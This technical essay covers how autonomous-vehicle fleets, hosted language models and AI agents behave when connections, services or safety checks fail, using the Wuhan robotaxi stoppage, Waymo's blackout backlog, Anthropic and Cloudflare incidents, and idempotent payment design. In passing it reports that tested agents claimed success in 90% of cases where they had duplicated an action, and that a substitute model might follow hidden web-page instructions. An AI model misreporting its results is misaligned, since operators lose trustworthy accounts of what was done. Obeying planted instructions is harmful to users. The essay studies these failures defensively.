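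If a car is allowed to drive only under remote supervision, it may lose its permission to move when it loses its connection. It still has to get out of traffic, so the operator should agree with the regulator in advance that it can do so unsupervised.

### When every machine loses it at once

Suppose 400 cars each lose their connection for ten minutes a day, at random times. On average, about three are offline at any moment, which a small recovery team can handle. If the cloud service fails, all 400 go offline at once. If they all need recovery, ten crews spending half an hour on each car would take 20 hours.

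The connection's average availability is the same whether the cars lose their ten minutes at different times or all at once. A designer who looks only at this average will miss the difference, just as one who multiplies the failure rates of two onboard channels will miss the causes that can make both fail together.

The same thing can happen to a medical image classifier that runs in the cloud. One hospital with 300 unread scans might borrow clinicians from its neighbours. If 50 hospitals lose the service on the same day, they have 15,000 unread scans between them, and no neighbour has clinicians to spare.

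For each remote dependence, the designer should record how many machines share it and whether the fallback needs it too. "Stop and call the operator" is a poor response to a lost connection if the call uses that connection. If a fleet of cars stops, recovery crews may need the roads that the cars are blocking. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, relays Chinese media's view of the mass robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan, which was that a safe stop can be right for one car but become a hazard to the city's traffic when dozens of cars do it together.

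### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go is the Chinese internet company Baidu's robotaxi service, and Wuhan is its largest market. Police there began receiving calls at 20:57 about cars that had stopped in the road and couldn't move, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a Hong Kong news report. Reuters cited a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Police reported no injuries. The car doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to get out into heavy traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with vehicles passing on both sides.

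One passenger told reporters that he had been stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. His car drove itself to the roadside shortly after ten o'clock, and police and a company driver reached him after eleven. HK01 reports that he had waited nearly two hours when the car moved, which would mean it had stopped well before the first police call. The two hours more likely cover the time until his rescue.

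#### The cause

Police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. Customer service staff told passengers it was a network problem. In July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, attributed the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping in place. The column cites no document or witness for this.

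The explanation is plausible because it would account for so many cars stopping together, and a car that later drives itself to the roadside evidently has working brakes, steering and perception. But a faulty software update could also have stopped the cars together, and an industry insider quoted soon after the event suspected a safety self-check.

On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Later press reports on the stoppage don't cite any published results. In September, the Chinese financial technology outlet 金融科技日报 reported in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) that the company still hadn't disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed. Lost communication is therefore still only a reported cause, and other operators can't check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

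#### Conflicting accounts

Reports differ on how many cars stopped. The July column gives 80 to 100, while Fakti.bg's *Около 200 автономни таксита блокираха внезапно в Китай*, a Bulgarian news report, gives about 200. Estimates of the Wuhan fleet also differ, from about 400 cars in 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) to more than 1,000 in Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. If 100 cars stopped, they could have been about a quarter of the fleet or less than a tenth. An investigator would want to know whether the other cars were parked, had kept their connection, or had lost it and carried on safely.

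Police didn't mention collisions in the statements the press quoted, but the July column and the Korean report both refer to rear-end collisions, and the Bulgarian report to a series of minor crashes. Minor collisions could have happened without injuring anyone, so these accounts may all be right.

Passengers also had different experiences with the emergency button. One reached an operator, who said staff were on their way, but nobody came and the passenger got out without help. The man on the elevated road said the button was useless and that the system kept disconnecting his calls. Either an overloaded call centre or a partly broken network could explain both experiences.

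According to the Chinese column of 9 July, most of the cars were standing under covers in remote car parks. According to the Korean report of 15 July, Baidu was already resuming operations in stages. In early August, about four months after the stoppage, residents reported that they could order cars again in three outer districts. These later accounts seem more reliable because some of the residents had completed rides. In one district, the app accepted orders but no car was available.

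### Permits and the new Chinese standard

At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles. According to 星岛头条's summary of that report, companies could not add cars, start new test projects or expand to other cities. Three government bodies had already told cities with pilot schemes to carry out safety checks. According to Fakti.bg, existing fleets could continue, and the competitors Pony.ai and WeRide kept operating in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the authorisations were in force again by 23 July.

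Meanwhile, China was finishing its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving. The draft ready in June addressed the problem suspected in Wuhan. According to 数智研究社's summary, if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the driving system must carry out a reasonable control strategy with its local equipment and may not leave the problem to remote staff.

The authorities approved the standard on 30 July as GB 44721-2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), and until then the 2024 version is only a recommendation. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. The official announcement mentions requirements for triggering and carrying out minimal-risk strategies but doesn't repeat the June clause, so a designer should check the wording in the published standard.

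The standard also requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. This requirement may matter as much as the clause on communication. A competent driver wouldn't stop in the middle lane of a ring road because their phone lost its signal, so a policy of stopping there whenever the connection drops would be hard to defend, whatever the communication clause says.

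Local rules have meanwhile come to rely more on remote staff. According to the tracker's summary, a Chongqing law in force since 1 November 2026 allows a safety officer to take over a vehicle through a cloud platform. Shanghai's rules require a minimal-risk response and the dispatch of staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. That is reasonable for one car, but if 100 cars stop at once and each member of staff can reach one or two in that time, the operator needs 50 to 100 people on standby. The rule will be hard to meet in such a failure unless most of the cars can leave the road by themselves.

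### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to a large part of San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treated dark signals as four-way stops, as designed, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm its choice. The outage produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

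The onboard computers were working, and in most cases the cars did what they should. The human support failed because it had too few people for the number of requests, so a second computer in every car wouldn't have helped.

*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger whose car drove normally through a quiet area, then stopped without explanation at a junction full of pedestrians, a minute from his destination. He tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked. The telephone line for passengers was also overloaded.

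Waymo's post doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the waiting times, so nobody outside the company can say how large the shortage was. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith considered other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The outage might have cut wireless communication, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that the queue was handled poorly, because he had seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry. Poor queue handling is consistent with what Waymo later wrote.

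Smith also noticed that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste effort, because a blocked car can't act on its answer until the car in front moves.

A Level 4 automated driving system has to deal with its own failures, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that Level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that merely pauses in an active lane until someone answers, in a way that a human driver would not, even if nobody is in the driver's seat.

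#### What has changed since

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. After the outage, it said it was adapting them to its current fleet size and would send the cars information about regional power cuts so they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for the fire and police services.

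These are announcements, and the post contains no results from a later outage. The cars also need a network to receive information about power cuts, which is another remote dependence. A car could infer a power cut by itself, for example after finding three dark signals in a row.

The industry has since published guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants, in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (August 2026). Well-trained assistants make fewer mistakes, but training alone doesn't determine how many an operator needs during a blackout.

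### How a small shortage becomes a long queue

The following numbers are invented, since the real ones aren't public. Suppose that 1,000 cars are driving during a power cut, each meets a dark signal every five minutes, and 5% of these meetings lead to a request for help:

1,000 ÷ 5 × 0.05 = 10 requests per minute

Each remote operator needs 30 seconds per request, so four operators clear eight requests a minute. The queue grows by two cars a minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting. A car that sends a new request then waits 120 ÷ 8 = 15 minutes for an answer.

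On a normal day, the same fleet might send one request every two minutes. The four would then be busy 6% of the time, and a manager might well conclude that the company had too many operators.

The calculation exaggerates a little, because cars that are waiting don't meet new signals. If *N* cars wait, the others send (1,000 − *N*) × 0.01 requests per minute, and the queue grows by 2 − 0.01*N* cars per minute. It reaches about 90 cars after an hour and eventually levels off at 200, a fifth of the fleet, with a wait of 25 minutes. But waiting cars also hold up traffic and confuse the cars behind them, which could easily push the share of requests above 5%.

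The operators can just keep up when that share is 4%, but at 10% the simple calculation gives a queue of 720 cars after an hour. A designer who plans staffing from ordinary days has no data on how high the share will go, because it rises when the surroundings become unusual.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Cars lose the connection | Staff are overloaded | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authority to pull over | Helps | Helps | The car misjudges the roadside with nobody checking |
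| Limits on simultaneous stops | Helps | Helps a little | Some cars drive for longer without support |
| Second network | Helps only if the first network is the cause | No help | More equipment to attack, and false confidence |
| Spare staff | No help | Helps | Inexperienced or hurried staff approve a wrong move |
| Early withdrawal of the fleet | Helps only if it starts before the connection fails | Helps | Stranded passengers, and unnecessary withdrawals |

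Letting each car pull over on its own authority deserves priority, because it works in both situations and doesn't require anyone to answer. In the queue example, if each car waits at most two minutes and then parks at the nearest suitable place, the queue can't grow beyond 16 cars, since the operators clear that many in two minutes. About two cars a minute would give up waiting. After an hour, roughly 100 would be parked at the roadside, where they would do much less harm than in a traffic lane.

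A car that asked for help because it was unsure should not cross the junction without an answer. The fleet sends ten requests a minute, so if the car's own choice were dangerous in one of every 1,000 doubtful cases, unaided crossings would produce a dangerous decision every 100 minutes on average. Pulling over can also go wrong, for instance if the car blocks a cycle lane or a fire station's exit, but usually at low speed. If there is no free space at the roadside, the car may still have to stop in its lane as a last resort.

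An operator can limit simultaneous stops in two ways. It can limit the number of its cars on any one bridge or tunnel in normal service, so that a failure can't leave 20 of them there. This means fewer trips but hardly reduces safety. The operator can also spread the stops over time. If 100 cars lose their connection together, each could wait a random time of up to ten minutes before looking for a parking place, so that about ten a minute start looking and they don't all compete for the same kerb. The rule that sets the delay has to be stored in the car, because a central controller couldn't reach the cars. With an average delay of five minutes, the 100 cars together drive for more than eight hours without support. If a car needs human help once in every hour of driving, about eight of them will need it during the delay and not get it. A car that can no longer drive safely must therefore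 ignore the delay and stop.

A second mobile network is usually less useful than it appears, because both networks can fail at once for the same reason. If each network is down 0.1% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down for about 32 seconds a year. If 5% of the outages have a common cause, such as a power cut that disables both companies' masts, both are down for about 26 minutes a year, probably when the traffic lights are out as well. If the fault was in Baidu's cloud platform, as some press reports say, a second network would only have connected the cars to the same broken servers. A second network is still worth having for passengers' emergency calls, provided these calls bypass the company's servers.

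In the queue example, two more operators would be enough to prevent the backlog. If they are on call and start after half an hour, 60 cars are already waiting, and six operators need another half hour to clear them. Having the four people on duty work faster instead would be risky. At 20 seconds per request rather than 30, they could answer 12 a minute, but they may miss a pedestrian at a crowded junction. Spare staff therefore need regular practice with real requests, and a sorting system that puts a car blocking a junction ahead of one in a side street.

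Withdrawing cars early reduces the number of requests. Suppose the operator orders half the fleet to park when 20 cars are waiting, which happens after ten minutes. The remaining 500 cars send five requests a minute, and the queue disappears in about seven minutes. However, some passengers have to get out during a blackout, far from their destinations, and the city loses transport when trams and trains may have stopped too. An operator who withdraws cars at every small disturbance will also soon face pressure to raise the threshold.

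The order to withdraw should go out while the cars are still connected. If 500 cars then each drive for 20 minutes to a depot, they meet 2,000 dark signals and send about 100 more requests. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park first, then brought them back to the depots in waves, which avoids most of this.

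## Handling failures of hosted language models and agents

A business that builds on a hosted language model usually has no backup if the service fails, unlike a driverless car, which still has a computer on board if it loses its data centre. The provider and the business need to decide in advance how they will notice that the answers have got worse, what they will do when part of the service is missing, and how an agent will behave if its platform fails halfway through an action.

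### When the service still answers, but worse

In August and September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's model Claude. The servers kept replying, so a check for missing replies would not have detected the bugs.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. According to Anthropic, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests sent many more short requests to those servers, and the misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the previous message, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude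 Code in this period had at least one misrouted message. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Starting on 25 August, a configuration error on the servers with Google's chips gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions contained a Thai word, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

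The third bug was in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. The model calculated token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Because of this rounding mismatch, the steps could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of the selection. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025, it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company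 did not report what share of requests this bug or the misplaced tokens affected.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

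A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect partly because it barely changes benchmark scores. Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a fault makes every answer it affects wrong. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the score drops by 0.64 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, engineers would need about 61,000 questions before the fault began and as many after. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the score drops by 12.8 points, and fewer than 200 questions each time would be enough.

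Testing each group of servers separately takes far fewer questions. A few dozen are enough to detect a group that spoils every answer, even if it handles only 0.8% of the traffic. The questions have to resemble the requests the group receives, since servers built for very long prompts may handle those well and short ones badly.

Anthropic rolled back the faulty changes, corrected the routing and switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of selecting tokens. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. On 12 September, the company announced on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for each problem and saw no ongoing issues. The routing fix didn't fully reach Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's until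 18 September, so customers had good reason to keep running their own tests.

#### Later investigations

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI found no single large cause for user complaints about its programming agent Codex. The team did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. They also found a separate bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team made both findings during a week when engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer.

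Fitch, an independent developer, describes a Codex fault that the investigation at the end of October 2025 missed. The fault entered a release on 1 October and changed the environment in which the agent's commands ran, without giving an error message. It was still present when Fitch reported it in January 2026.

Anthropic had a comparable case in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

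- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. This was a deliberate choice, which it reversed on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have deleted old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

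The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets, a step OpenAI had already taken.

Acknowledging a problem slowly also does harm. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. If a provider announces early that it is investigating reports of worse answers, it will sometimes raise a false alarm, but the warning lets customers double-check important work.

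Taking suspect servers out of service reduces capacity. If a suspect group handles 10% of the traffic and the rest of the service runs at 80% of its capacity, removing the group raises that to 89%. If the rest were already at 95%, removing the group would overload it and cause an outage, which is worse than a few bad answers. A provider that wants to act on weak evidence therefore needs spare servers. Undoing a recent software change usually takes less capacity, and Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4 without reproducing the compiler bug on that model.

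### When a part is missing

A hosted service depends on many parts besides the model, such as login, search, safety filters and the tools an agent uses. When one of them stops responding, the service has four basic choices.

| Response | Works well when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A wrong or unchecked answer would do more harm than none | The user needed the service urgently |
| Queue | The work can wait, such as overnight summaries | The answer arrives after it has lost its use |
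| Retry | The fault is brief and repeating the request is harmless | Retries overload the service, or an action happens twice |
| Switch to another model | A tested substitute is available | The substitute behaves differently and nobody notices |

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 800. After a five-minute failure, 240,000 requests are waiting. The service can handle 200 extra requests a second, so it needs 20 minutes to clear them. If every client instead immediately retries each failed request twice, the load rises to 2,400 requests a second and the service may not recover. Clients should wait longer after each failure, add a random delay so they don't all retry together, and stop after a few attempts. Queued requests also need an expiry time, as sensor data in a car does.

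#### What changes with the model

Switching keeps the service available, but it can change four things that users don't see.

The most obvious difference between a model and its fallback is ability, including how well each handles failed requests. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models as agents on simulated services for billing, email and similar work, and made some of their requests fail. In one group of tests, the action had wholly or partly taken effect, and the agent could have checked this. GPT-6 Astra never repeated such an action, while GPT-5.4 mini repeated one in 21% of cases and the much older GPT-4.1 in 83%. A business that falls back from the strongest of these models to a cheap one could charge customers twice, even if the cheap model writes good emails.

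Switching to another provider can also remove safeguards, both those trained into the model and the separate filters that the provider runs. The new model may refuse different requests, or follow hidden instructions in a web page that the old model would have ignored.

Software expects a model's tool commands in an exact format. Codex, for example, edits files with a special format for listing changes. A substitute model that gets such a format slightly wrong may fail at every step or put the right value in the wrong field.

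The substitute may also lack part of the context. If a conversation has grown to 600,000 tokens and the substitute accepts only 200,000, the software has to shorten the conversation, for instance by summarizing it. In OpenAI's evaluations, Codex got worse with each summary within a session. The substitute may also be unable to use the original model's stored reasoning. Claude's behavior in March 2026 suggests that this loss can make a model forgetful.

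A business should treat a substitute model as a separate product, with its own instructions and safety tests. Until the model passes those tests, the business could let it read and draft but not make payments or delete anything. The software should record which model produced each answer and tell the user about the switch when the difference matters.

### When a safety check is missing

A check fails open if the system lets requests through while the check is unavailable, and it fails closed if the system blocks them. Fail-open favours availability, and fail-closed favours whatever the check protects.

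Cloudflare's network carries traffic for a large number of websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions made a query return duplicate rows, and the query's results went into the file that lists the model's input features. Cloudflare (2025) says the model normally used about 60 features and the software had room for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. (The company also says the file doubled in size, which wouldn't take 60 features past 200, so one of these figures must be loose.)

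The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed on the file and returned error pages. The older version kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots then blocked many real visitors, while others noticed nothing. Anyone who only counted error pages would have considered the older version healthy. Marking the score as "unknown" would have been safer than using a number that already had a meaning.

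The file was also hard to identify as the cause. A program generated a new one every five minutes, and at first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. The network recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing, about three hours after the first errors. A backlog of login attempts and retries then overloaded the customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30.

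Other services reacted to the same outage in different ways. The email filter lost one of its sources of data on senders' reputations and kept running with less accurate spam detection, which had no critical effect on customers. The service that controls access to companies' internal applications refused new logins, so nobody got in unchecked. Both reactions seem right, because letting through a little more spam does much less harm than letting unchecked users into internal systems.

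Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that the company should have let the traffic pass with a reasonable default score. By May 2026, Cloudflare had decided that its software should first keep using the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, the software fails open or closed as decided for each case, and the bot model fails open.

Google had a similar outage in June 2025. According to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025), blank fields in a policy crashed the software that checks customers' quotas, and copies of the policy reached every region within seconds. Google's plan, reproduced on the status page of the ticketing company Ventrata, was to make the checking software fail open, so that requests go through when the check fails. Failing open on a quota check would probably cause some excess use at worst, but failing open on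 a permission check could let strangers read private data.

#### A rule for choosing

Let *q* be the share of requests that the check would rightly have stopped, *H* the average harm if one of them gets through, and *B* the harm of refusing a legitimate request. When *q* is small, letting everything through does less harm if

*q* × *H* < *B*

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, failing open is better than failing closed as long as a harmful request does less than 10,000 times as much damage as a refusal. This condition plausibly holds for a tool that rewrites emails, but not for an agent that can empty a bank account.

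The least reliable part of this calculation is *q*, because it can change during the outage. If attackers learn that a filter fails open, they can overload it and then send their requests. If *q* rises to one in ten, failing open is justified only when *H* is less than ten times *B*. A filter against deliberate misuse should therefore fail closed more readily than one against accidental mistakes. Using an old version of a filter's rules is a good compromise, but this works poorly for permissions because someone may have revoked them in the meantime.

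Failing closed need not slow down normal operation. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) gave agents 100 actions with invalid or outdated permission. A fail-open version carried out all 100, while a simple fail-closed version carried out none and was no slower. But the permission check was working in these trials, so they don't show how many legitimate actions a system would refuse if the check crashed.

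#### When refusing does harm

During the November outage, Cloudflare's customers needed to log in and change their settings to restore their websites. Many couldn't, because the login page depended on a bot check that had failed. Cloudflare's security systems also blocked some staff from the tools they needed for the repair. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 people practised using them. These emergency routes are a security risk, so few people should be able to use them without leaving a record.

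Suppose someone tells a health chatbot that a child has swallowed tablets, and the filter for medical answers is down. Both an unchecked answer and a message saying only "Service unavailable, try again later" could be dangerous. The system can instead show a fixed message with the emergency and poison-control numbers, which works without the model or the filter. Designers should look for a similar fallback wherever users may arrive in an emergency.

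### When an agent stops halfway through an action

An agent sends a bank a request to pay a supplier $480, but the agent's server crashes before the bank's reply arrives. By the time the server restarts, the bank may have made the payment, or it may never have received the request.

An idempotency key and a durable log both help when a crash interrupts an agent's request to a bank. The key is a unique request number that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and return the original result instead of carrying it out again. The log is a record on storage that survives the crash.

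| What the agent has | What it does after the restart | Result if the bank had already paid |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Starts the task again | Pays $960 |
| Log only | Sees that it tried, and asks the bank | Pays once, if the payment is already visible |
| Number only | Has lost the number and creates a new one | Pays $960, unless it can recompute the old number from the invoice |
| Both | Finds the old number and uses it again | Pays once |

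With both, the full sequence is:

1. The agent writes the request number, payee, amount and "about to send" to the log, and waits until the storage confirms it.
2. It sends the request with the number.
3. The bank saves the payment and the number together.
4. The agent's server crashes and restarts.
5. The agent finds the unfinished entry and asks the bank about that number.
6. If the bank has paid, the agent marks the entry as finished. If not, it checks that the payment is still wanted and permitted, and sends it again with the same number.

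The agent has to write the log entry before it sends the request. Otherwise, a crash between the two would leave a payment with no record.

Xu tested these parts separately, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. With all parts in place, the agent software repeated none of 200 actions after a crash or a duplicate request, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. Without the log and the functions tied to it, all 170 actions in one comparison took effect without appearing in the agent's records. When the agent kept the log but didn't check the target system, it repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes after an action it couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect.

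The study is a single-author preprint. It reused 24 constructed cases and ran on one computer at a time, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of trials. The protection also made the software about seven times slower, though that hardly matters for an agent that pays a few invoices an hour.

#### Why looking first isn't always enough

Many agents already check before they retry. Li found that six frontier models repeated an action in only 0.5% of cases when it had taken effect but the confirmation was lost, compared with 56% when the original request was still on its way. For example, a payment request might time out at noon. At 12:01 the agent checks the account, sees no payment and pays again. The original request then arrives at 12:02, and the payment goes through twice.

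Li also proves that checking can't rule this out unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. In the simulation, when every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%. With request numbers, the agent doesn't have to wait, because a late original and its repeat carry the same number. When all the simulated services accepted such numbers, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. There were no duplicates in 432 cases where the agent reused its original number after a delayed request. In two other cases, an agent made up a new number for the repeat and the action was duplicated, so it is safer for the surrounding software to choose the number and keep it fixed.

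That software also must not repeat a request without checking whether the first attempt worked. Adding the automatic retries common in programming libraries reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. The accounts need to be checked directly, because agents reported success in 90% of the cases in which they had duplicated something.

Request numbers also have limits. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes an interface that requires them but by default detects repeats for only 24 hours. An agent that crashes on Friday evening and resumes on Monday could pay again even if it reuses the old number, so after such a gap it should first check whether the payment went through. The interface computes the number from selected details of the request. If these were only the payee and the amount, two genuine payments of $480 to the same payee on one day would count as one, so the details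 should include the invoice number.

#### Permissions and the state of the world

An approval should name the payment it covers and expire after a fixed time. If a manager's approval is valid for ten minutes and the outage lasts two hours, the agent may still ask the bank what happened to the payment, because asking changes nothing. It must not resend the request, even with the original request number, because if the first request never arrived, the second would make a new payment without valid approval.

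Before resuming, the agent also has to check what else has changed. A colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have cancelled it. Some target systems can enforce part of this check. In Xu's trials, even the simplest software never repeated a change if the target system accepted it only from a particular earlier state, such as moving a case from "open" to "closed".

Tibo reports that Codex sometimes deleted a file and created it again after an edit failed. If the agent stops between the two steps, the file is lost. The agent can prevent this by writing the new version under a temporary name and then replacing the old file in one operation. Before replacing it, the agent should compare the old file with the version it last read, in case somebody edited it during the outage.

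This caution leaves some work unfinished. In Xu's trials, when the software had trouble saving its evidence of an action, it did not mark 75 of 100 actions as complete. For payments, that is usually better than guessing, but an agent that orders medicine for a ward can't leave an uncertain order unresolved over a weekend. A duplicate delivery of medicine is better than none, provided nobody gives a patient a double dose, so the designer should decide for each action whether to risk repeating it or leaving it undone.

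Handing uncertain cases to a person works well when there are few of them. In Li's tests, when a service offered no way to look up the result, frontier models asked a human operator in 87% of cases, and they duplicated fewer actions than when they could look it up. But a data-centre failure can interrupt thousands of agents at once and overload the staff, as happened to Waymo's remote workers during the San Francisco power cut. The software therefore has to resolve most cases itself by querying the bank.

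## Testing the failure behaviour and deciding when to return to service

Engineers need to cause failures deliberately to find out whether the planned responses, checks and fallbacks work. They can do this first on a bench, with the real computers and a simulated road, and later on a closed track. For a hosted service, they can run the same tests on a copy of the live system.

| Test | Pass criterion | Record to keep |
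|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | The checks catch at least the claimed share of harmful faults, and the slowest response fits the available time | Fault, place, moment, input, software versions, time of alarm, commands sent |
| Power and network removed | The car makes a controlled stop without outside help and stays stopped | Voltages, time each part went off, stopping place, anything that restarted by itself |
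| Overload | Essential outputs meet every deadline, and the system refuses other work | Load, slowest response, refused requests, temperature, clock speed |
| Backup lost | The system notices within a set time, reports the loss and limits further operation | Time from loss to report, distance driven without a reserve |
| Failure during a switch | Two controllers never command the brakes together, and any gap stays below a set limit | Both controllers' commands, timed by one clock |
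| Two failures together | The system still reaches its last fallback state | The pair, the reason for choosing it, the final state |

The team should set each pass criterion before the test and measure the result at the brakes or on the user's screen. A computer that has lost power can't log what happens next, so the recorder needs its own battery and clock.

### Running the six tests

The fault injection described earlier measured a fault's effect on a model, but here the team injects faults into the complete system, including its checks and fallbacks. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) suggests "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" as prompts for choosing the faults. An intermittent fault might omit a pedestrian from a car's object list in every fifth frame, and an erroneous but credible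 one might shift the pedestrian's position by half a metre.

The system passes only if its slowest run is within the time limit. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from a lorry, had 1.1 seconds to detect the failure and switch. If a single run takes 1.3 seconds, the system fails, even if the average is 0.3 seconds.

To claim 90% coverage, the team needs to test at least 29 harmful faults with no misses, because a system with only 90% coverage would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. If one random fault in 20 is harmful, the team has to inject about 580 faults to get 29 harmful ones. To claim 99%, it needs about 300 harmful faults, or about 6,000 injections. The team should also repeat the drives without faults to count false alarms.

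A complete loss of power is easy to test, but real power supplies also sag, or drop out for a tenth of a second and return. A computer may then restart with an empty memory while the car is moving. It's worth repeating the test with a cold battery and with an old one.

To test a network failure, the team first blocks the connection completely and then connects the car to a server that never answers. NASA's software guidance recommends that autonomous systems be able to recover from errors by themselves without causing a hazardous or catastrophic event, which is also a good standard for a car that loses its network. When the connection returns, the car must not carry out queued commands. Testing one car can't show what happens when a whole fleet loses the service, so the team needs to simulate that.

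To test overload, the team adds work until outputs become late. If the system runs in a car, the team can also heat the computer until the chip lowers its clock speed. For a hosted service that can answer 1,000 requests a second, the team might send 1,500 a second for ten minutes. The service passes if it answers about 1,000 a second on time and refuses the rest instead of letting a queue build up.

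When only the backup fails, the main system keeps working, so nothing seems wrong. The most revealing test is to disconnect the backup's radar but leave its heartbeat signal running. The car fails the test if it still starts a new trip.

To test a failure during a switch, the team stops the main computer and then interrupts the takeover. The team can stop the fallback just after it gets control, or let the main computer recover halfway through the takeover.

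These interruptions need careful timing. If a switch takes 200 milliseconds and is vulnerable for only two of them, a randomly timed failure has a 1% chance of hitting the weak spot. The team would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Triggering the failure one millisecond later on each attempt covers the whole switch in 200 attempts.

The test should also check for rapid switching in and out of autonomous operation. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that can navigate by itself only in wide channels and so keeps handing control to its crew and taking it back. One remedy they suggest is a minimum time before the system can change state again. They treat resuming autonomous operation inside the intended conditions as normal, but starting it outside them as a system error that should never happen.

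Twenty failures make 190 pairs, and testing each pair occurring together in 15 driving situations takes 2,850 tests. The team can start with pairs that have a common cause, such as a power fault that affects two computers. It can then test pairs in which one failure can stay hidden for a long time, and pairs in which the second failure disables the response to the first.

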